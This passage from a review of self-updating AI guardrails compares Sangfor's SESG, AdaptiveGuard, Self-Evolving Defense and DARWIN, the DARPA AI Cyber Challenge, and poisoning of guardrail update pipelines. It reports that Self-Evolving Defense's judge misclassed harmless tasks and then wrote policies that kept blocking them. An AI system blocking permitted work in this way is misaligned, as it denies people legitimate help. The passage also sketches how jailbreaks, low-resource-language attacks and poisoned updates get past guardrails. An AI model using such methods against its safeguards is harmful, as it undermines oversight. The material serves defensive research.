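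Neither figure includes the time before anyone notices a threat, which could be longer than the round. SESG's larger benefit may be handling more threats. The team could previously handle three or four new ones a month, and SESG handled 14 in about two months.

### What happened to the older protections

The guardrail kept almost everything it had learned. These are its F1 scores on Sangfor's own test requests, most of them from real traffic:

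| Threat, in order of arrival | Original guardrail | After the round for that threat | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about which country a place belongs to | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Promotion of gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second jailbreak technique | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

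The guardrail's scores on threats it had already learned never fell by more than 0.9 points from one version to the next, probably because it was retrained on all the earlier examples. Of its scores on six public tests of general screening, five ended slightly higher than they began and one slightly lower, after a temporary drop of 4 points in round four.

The rule offers less protection than these results suggest because it compares each guardrail only with the previous version, so small losses could add up. The FDA's comparison with the original device is meant to prevent this.

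### The fifteenth threat

From April to June 2026, 15 threats required an update, and SESG dealt with 14 of them without people taking over. The other was an attack in a language for which AI models have little training data. SESG failed twice, then passed it to the security team. Ming and colleagues do not report whether the team succeeded or how long it took.

They attribute the failure to poor training examples, because the models that generate SESG's training data are themselves weak in such languages. The guardrail and its updater thus had the same weakness, and an attacker who found it in one would have found it in the other. More attempts with the same models would probably not have helped.

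One failure in 15 trials is a rate of about 7 per cent, but with so few trials, the result is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.2 to 32 per cent (a two-sided 95 per cent interval). The 15 trials also include only threats that somebody noticed.

### What checks the updater, and what can change it

Sangfor relies on three safeguards against a bad update: people confirm each threat, SESG checks the training examples, and the new guardrail has to pass the tests. These safeguards are not fully independent. The team's description in step 1 guides both the models that write the examples and the rules that check them. If the description draws the line between harmful and harmless requests in the wrong place, the examples will be wrong and the checks will pass them. The same team also helped build the test sets.

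Ming and colleagues also tested the final guardrail on attacks from three published studies, one for each jailbreak technique. It scored 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. These sets contain no harmless requests, so the only possible errors are missed attacks, and the scores mean that the guardrail missed about 11, 6 and 14 per cent of them. This is a large improvement on the original guardrail, which missed about 40 per cent of the first set and 44 per cent of the third, but a persistent attacker could still expect to get through.

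SESG replaces the guardrail's weights, adds to its training data, recalculates the novelty threshold and writes new checking rules for each threat. Ming and colleagues describe no changes to the order of the steps, the pass marks, the ten categories of harm or the role of people. SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so engineers would have to redesign the process before it could respond to attackers who spread a harmful request over a long conversation. The six rounds are good evidence that a mostly fixed process can update a guardrail, but they do not test whether Sangfor can safely update the process itself.

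### Three other designs

Sangfor's guardrail faced new threats from its customers' traffic, but nobody tested it with an attacker who studied each new version and tried again. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail against an automated attacker that could revise its requests up to 60 times. The guardrail caught 98.2 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard set, but the attacker got 99.7 per cent of its attacks past it.

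Yang and colleagues' AdaptiveGuard looks for prompts unlike its training data and then adjusts a small number of added weights. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the AI model's weights unchanged. After each task, a second copy of the model judges whether the first did something harmful. If so, the system writes a policy for avoiding that mistake. In later tasks, it adds relevant policies to the model's instructions. DARWIN trains a guardrail and an automated attacker against each other in rounds.

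| | AdaptiveGuard | Self-Evolving Defense | DARWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A small set of added weights | A library of written policies | The guardrail's weights |
| Attacks used in the test | Ten published types, fixed in advance | Two programs that revised their prompts against the running defence | A program that kept adding new methods |
| Main result | Detected about 96% of the attacks as unfamiliar; reached its best blocking rate after a median of two examples | Attack success fell from 98% to 17.8% for one program and from 50% to 7.8% for the other | Success of attack families left out of training fell from 54% to 26% |
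| Effect on ordinary use | F1 score of about 85 on ordinary prompts, almost unchanged by updates | Score on harmless tasks fell from 67.3 to 63.1 in one test | Passed nearly all ordinary harmless prompts, but blocked 20% in one set chosen to look suspicious |
| Did the attacker adapt? | No | Yes | Yes |

AdaptiveGuard's results are the hardest to apply to real use. Before the test, it was trained to recognise unfamiliar prompts using 17,176 jailbreaks, so the ten types in the test may not have been entirely new to it. Its detector also raised about 33 false alarms on 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5 per cent. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, 100,000 prompts would produce about 96 correct alarms and 3,500 false ones. Someone would have to sort them before the guardrail learned from them. The update experiment avoided this problem by using only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly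 identified.

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. It scored well on the jailbreak techniques, between 92.5 and 94.5, but only 18.8 on the false territorial claims and 70.1 on the dangerous safety advice. Its detector never flagged those last two threats because the prompts looked ordinary. Sangfor has an interest in this comparison, but the explanation is plausible, since the detector looks for unusual wording and a false claim can be worded plainly.

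The evidence for Self-Evolving Defense is stronger because the attackers could respond to it. Le and colleagues also tested how much continued learning added to what the system had already learned. On another model, one of the attack programs succeeded 23.4 per cent of the time with no defence, 13.4 per cent when they froze the policy library after the first 100 harmful tasks, and 9.4 per cent when the library kept growing. Continued learning helped, but most of the improvement came from the early policies.

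The advantage over fixed defences also depends on the model. In a separate test on that same model, Self-Evolving Defense held the attack program to 8.5 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent for the best fixed defence.

The judge is the weak point in this design. It is the same model as the one it judges, so an attack that misleads one may mislead the other, and the system would then learn nothing from it. The judge also classed a few harmless tasks as harmful because they included a step that looks suspicious on its own, and the new policies then blocked similar harmless tasks. No person reviews the policies, and Le and colleagues did not test whether a better judge would help.

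DARWIN provides the clearest evidence that training against a changing attacker helps with attacks left out of training. In the same test, a guardrail trained against a fixed set of 50 methods let through 49 per cent of attacks from the excluded families, compared with DARWIN's 26 per cent. But each improvement in the attacker exposed new weaknesses. With 150 methods, the attacker succeeded 84 per cent of the time against the guardrail from the 50-method stage. Developers would have to keep running the loop, and it can prepare the guardrail only for methods that the automated attacker can find or invent, while real attackers may find others.

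### Finding and repairing software flaws

DARPA tested a different kind of self-updating defence in its AI Cyber Challenge, where AI systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The systems ran for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the competition's records and the teams' code. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers hid 63 flaws, mostly invented but modelled on past mistakes, in widely used open-source programs. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, the systems had no internet access beyond approved language models and resources needed to build them.

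A system earned 1 to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed and 3 to 6 for repairing it without breaking the program. It also earned points for judging other tools' warnings and for linking related findings correctly. Early answers earned more, and a large share of wrong answers reduced the total score. The organisers tested each repair against every team's inputs, so a repair that blocked only its own team's example could fail. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that they also checked the repairs by hand afterwards.

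DARPA reported that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. The other four teams scored 153.7, 135.9, 105.0 and 9.6.

Team Atlanta's system scored nearly twice as many points as its nearest rival, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability rather than to skill at finding and repairing flaws. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but fell behind partway through, probably because one large program needed about a terabyte of disk space. The last-placed system stopped working when its central computer ran out of memory. Another team came second at proving that flaws existed but lost most of its points for repairs because of a fault in its submission software. Team Atlanta's system also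 failed silently on every challenge from one program.

These failures occurred even though the teams had been through three practice rounds. They suggest that a developer who tests only how well a system designs repairs may miss the faults most likely to stop it in use. Only about 32 per cent of Theori's repairs were correct, and the penalty for wrong answers dropped it from second place to third.

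The final was a good test of whether systems could repair flaws they had not seen before. But the flaws did not change in response to the repairs, and nobody tried to sabotage the systems. The scores also did not cover delivering repairs to users, which may take longer than writing them.

### Attacks on the update process

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can poison the update pipeline of a rapid-response defence, teaching it something false. They say this kind of defence is already used in production. None of the tests of Sangfor's guardrail, AdaptiveGuard, Self-Evolving Defense or DARWIN included an attacker who tried this. The adaptive attackers in those tests tried only to get harmful requests through.

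The designs differ in how much they would depend on catching such an attempt automatically. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates itself without human help, using public datasets, research papers and its own earlier misses. Starting with no stored knowledge, it raised its detection rate from 3 to 80 per cent after an average of 90 hostile prompts. But it chooses datasets partly by their popularity, which is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with them.

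Sangfor keeps a person at the start of each round partly to prevent poisoning. This took two hours per threat, or about 30 hours for all 15, which seems a small amount of time. Ming and colleagues believe that the check makes the process "hard to poison", but they did not test this. The team confirms the original examples, while software checks most of the 4,000 that follow. The final tests would also miss a hidden weakness that appeared only in kinds of request missing from the test sets.

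Sangfor retrains each version from the base model, which would make a poisoned update easier to reverse because the company can remove the bad examples and train a clean replacement. Until someone discovers the problem, though, those examples stay in the training data for every later version, so their effect would be less likely to fade. An independent team could test the process by sending tainted material through the channels Sangfor already uses, including customer reports and live traffic, and recording how often a tainted update reached a copy of the guardrail and how many versions passed before anyone noticed.
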